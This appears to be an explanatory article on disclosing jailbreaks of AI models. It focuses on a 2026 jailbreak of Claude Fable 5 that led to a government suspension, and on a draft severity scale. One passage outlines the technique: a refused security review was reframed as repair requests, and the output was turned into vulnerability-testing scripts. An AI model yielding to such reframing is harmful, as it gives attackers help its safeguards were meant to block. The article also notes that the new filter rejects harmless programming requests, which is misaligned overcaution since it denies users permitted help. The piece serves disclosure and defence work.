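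Anthropic already has a more open programme for attacks that get cybersecurity help from its model Claude Fable 5. Anyone can take part without an NDA, tell other developers and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But it does not pay, and according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has written that researchers without a well-paid official channel may be tempted to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

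Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the cyber programme is more open because of outside pressure, not because the risk is lower. The pressure was real, as the next case shows, but the risks also differ. If a jailbroken model finds a hole in a shop's software, the shop can patch it. There is no similar fix for people's vulnerability to nerve gas, so there is a case for keeping the chemical programme more secret.

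Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that developers may ignore reports for fear of lawsuits, since a record that a company knew about a danger could later help someone prove negligence. This is plausible, but they do not show that any developer ignored a report for this reason. Both writers have a stake in the matter because Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers.

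In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would grade submissions by a common standard, inform all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and pay researchers from a fund financed by the developers. It would also publish how long each developer took to repair its models, which would inform the public without revealing the attacks.

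### When is a jailbreak fixed?

An embargo usually ends when the company has released a repair, but what counts as a repair for a language model is unclear. Google says that solving such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both can be right, because a new filter may quickly stop one family of attacks while the model remains vulnerable to others.

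The furniture shop's filter might pass if judged by its replay rate of 1.5 percent but fail if judged by the 9 percent rate from fresh attacks. To avoid a dispute over which figure counts, the red team and the filter's developer should agree at the start on who will write the fresh attacks, how many attempts each one gets, what success rate is acceptable and how many honest customers the filter may block.

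The embargo also needs a fixed end date that applies even if the repair fails the test. Without one, a developer could postpone publication indefinitely by never finishing the repair. If the attack still works on that date, the red team can publish its type and success rate but withhold the exact text.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a private report about a jailbreak led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

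On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Axios does not say whether Amazon had told Anthropic first, as coordinated disclosure would normally require.

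The order arrived on Friday afternoon and barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order (3)* (2026). *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes it as the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

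Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. Willison (2026) had a script sending Fable a greeting about once a minute, and the replies stopped at 9.59 pm Eastern time. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* pointed out that businesses whose software relied on Fable could lose service even if all their staff were American.

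Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from unnamed people who spoke to Axios. They regarded the jailbreak as a national security threat because it gave access to parts of Mythos, which they believed had passed a threshold of danger that other models had not reached. One source complained of Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" and said the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. An official said the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said officials had given the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without providing details of the threat.

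Anthropic, an interested party, disputed the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter did not explain the concern in detail, and that the technique had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also by Anthropic, adds that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anyone without a copy of Amazon's report cannot check this comparison.

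Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and built Microsoft's first bug bounty, did get a copy of the report from Anthropic. Willison records that she told The Atlantic the company was not paying her. By her account, the researchers gave the models code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable refused when they asked directly for a security review but helped when they asked for repairs, and they turned its output by hand into scripts that tested those repairs. She considers these ordinary defensive requests and thinks nobody can remove the model's ability to answer them without making it worse at fixing bugs. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

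Moussouris's account is good evidence that the jailbreak posed little danger, because she knows the field and read the report. It also confirms that Fable helped after refusing a similar request, so officials had some reason to ask how well the safeguards worked. But the seriousness of a safeguard failure depends on what gets through, and the public evidence suggests that little got through in this case.

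The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also reports. Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic also says government researchers tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

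Anthropic admits that the new filter also rejects harmless programming requests more often, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* lists this among its main points. Fable passes blocked requests to an older model, so these users still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one. If Moussouris is right, some of these users are defenders trying to repair their own code.

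### A scale for severity

When officials learned of Amazon's finding, they had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The levels are 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

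The level depends on four scores. *Capability gain* (*G*) measures how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. *Breadth* (*B*) measures how many kinds of attack it helps with, and *ease of weaponization* (*W*) measures how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack. *Discoverability* (*D*) measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. If *G* is 0, scoring stops and the level is CJS-0. Otherwise the level comes from the sum

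*S* = *G* + *B* + *W* + *D*

Reviewers may raise the resulting level, for example if no repair is likely soon, but they may not lower it.

Suppose a researcher has a jailbreak that gets a model to find security flaws in the payment software of online shops. The jailbreak took months to develop, and the researcher has told only the model's developer about it. The table gives the jailbreak's scores, first if no other available tool can find these flaws and then if a free scanner can.

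| | No other tool finds the holes, jailbreak private | No other tool finds the holes, jailbreak published | A free scanner finds the holes, jailbreak private or published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High | High | 0 |
| Breadth | Medium | Medium | No score needed |
| Ease of weaponization | Medium | Medium | No score needed |
| Discoverability | 0 | Full score | No score needed |
| Level | Set by the first three scores | The same or higher | CJS-0 |

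Publishing the jailbreak adds the full discoverability score to *S*, which may raise the finding by a level. If the scanner already finds the vulnerabilities, publication changes nothing, because attackers could use the scanner themselves.

Publishing the software flaws themselves can instead make a jailbreak less serious. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find it in December 2021 would have been serious if no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0.

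The scale applies the idea of marginal risk, and it would have helped the officials who received Amazon's report. If Anthropic's tests are right, the finding in that report had a capability gain of about 0. But the scale should be treated with caution, because Anthropic lost its product for nearly three weeks and then helped write a scale on which the finding looks harmless. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the draft, but they want it to become a standard that no single developer controls. They also want other developers to join and the scale to cover other catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons.

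The draft has other weaknesses. It measures capability gain against what else is available, so if a competitor released an equally capable model with no safeguards, the scores for Fable jailbreaks would fall towards 0 even though attackers had become more dangerous. Discoverability is also ambiguous. A technique that is very easy to find gets the full score and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0, but many jailbreaks fit both descriptions. Somebody else can still find an easy one even if the reporter keeps quiet.

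### What to send and what to publish

A researcher who finds a new attack on a product in use should normally report it to every developer known to be affected, through a coordinator if there are many. If the capability gain is high, the researcher should also tell the government at the same time and include evidence of what weaker tools can do. The public debate about Fable lacked such evidence until Anthropic supplied its own.

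Users should learn that a weakness exists as soon as they can act on it. Announcing it earlier mainly attracts attackers.

The right length for the embargo depends on the repair needed. Anthropic had its new filter ready 18 days after the order, so a developer under pressure can sometimes block a known technique much faster than the few months customary for software. Retraining a model may take longer, and other companies may need time to update products built on it.

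When the embargo ends, the researcher can publish the type of attack, its success rate before and after the repair, the number of harmless requests the repair blocks, and how each developer responded. Other people can use this information to choose products and plan tests. The exact text of the attack should stay available only on request while it still works on widely used models. Publishing full code and data is easier to justify for attacks written for a game or for a model no longer in use, provided the attacks do not also work on current products.

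A developer that has ignored the report should not be able to delay any of this. Its users may still be vulnerable, which is a good reason to withhold the prompt, but they also have the most to gain from knowing the success rate.
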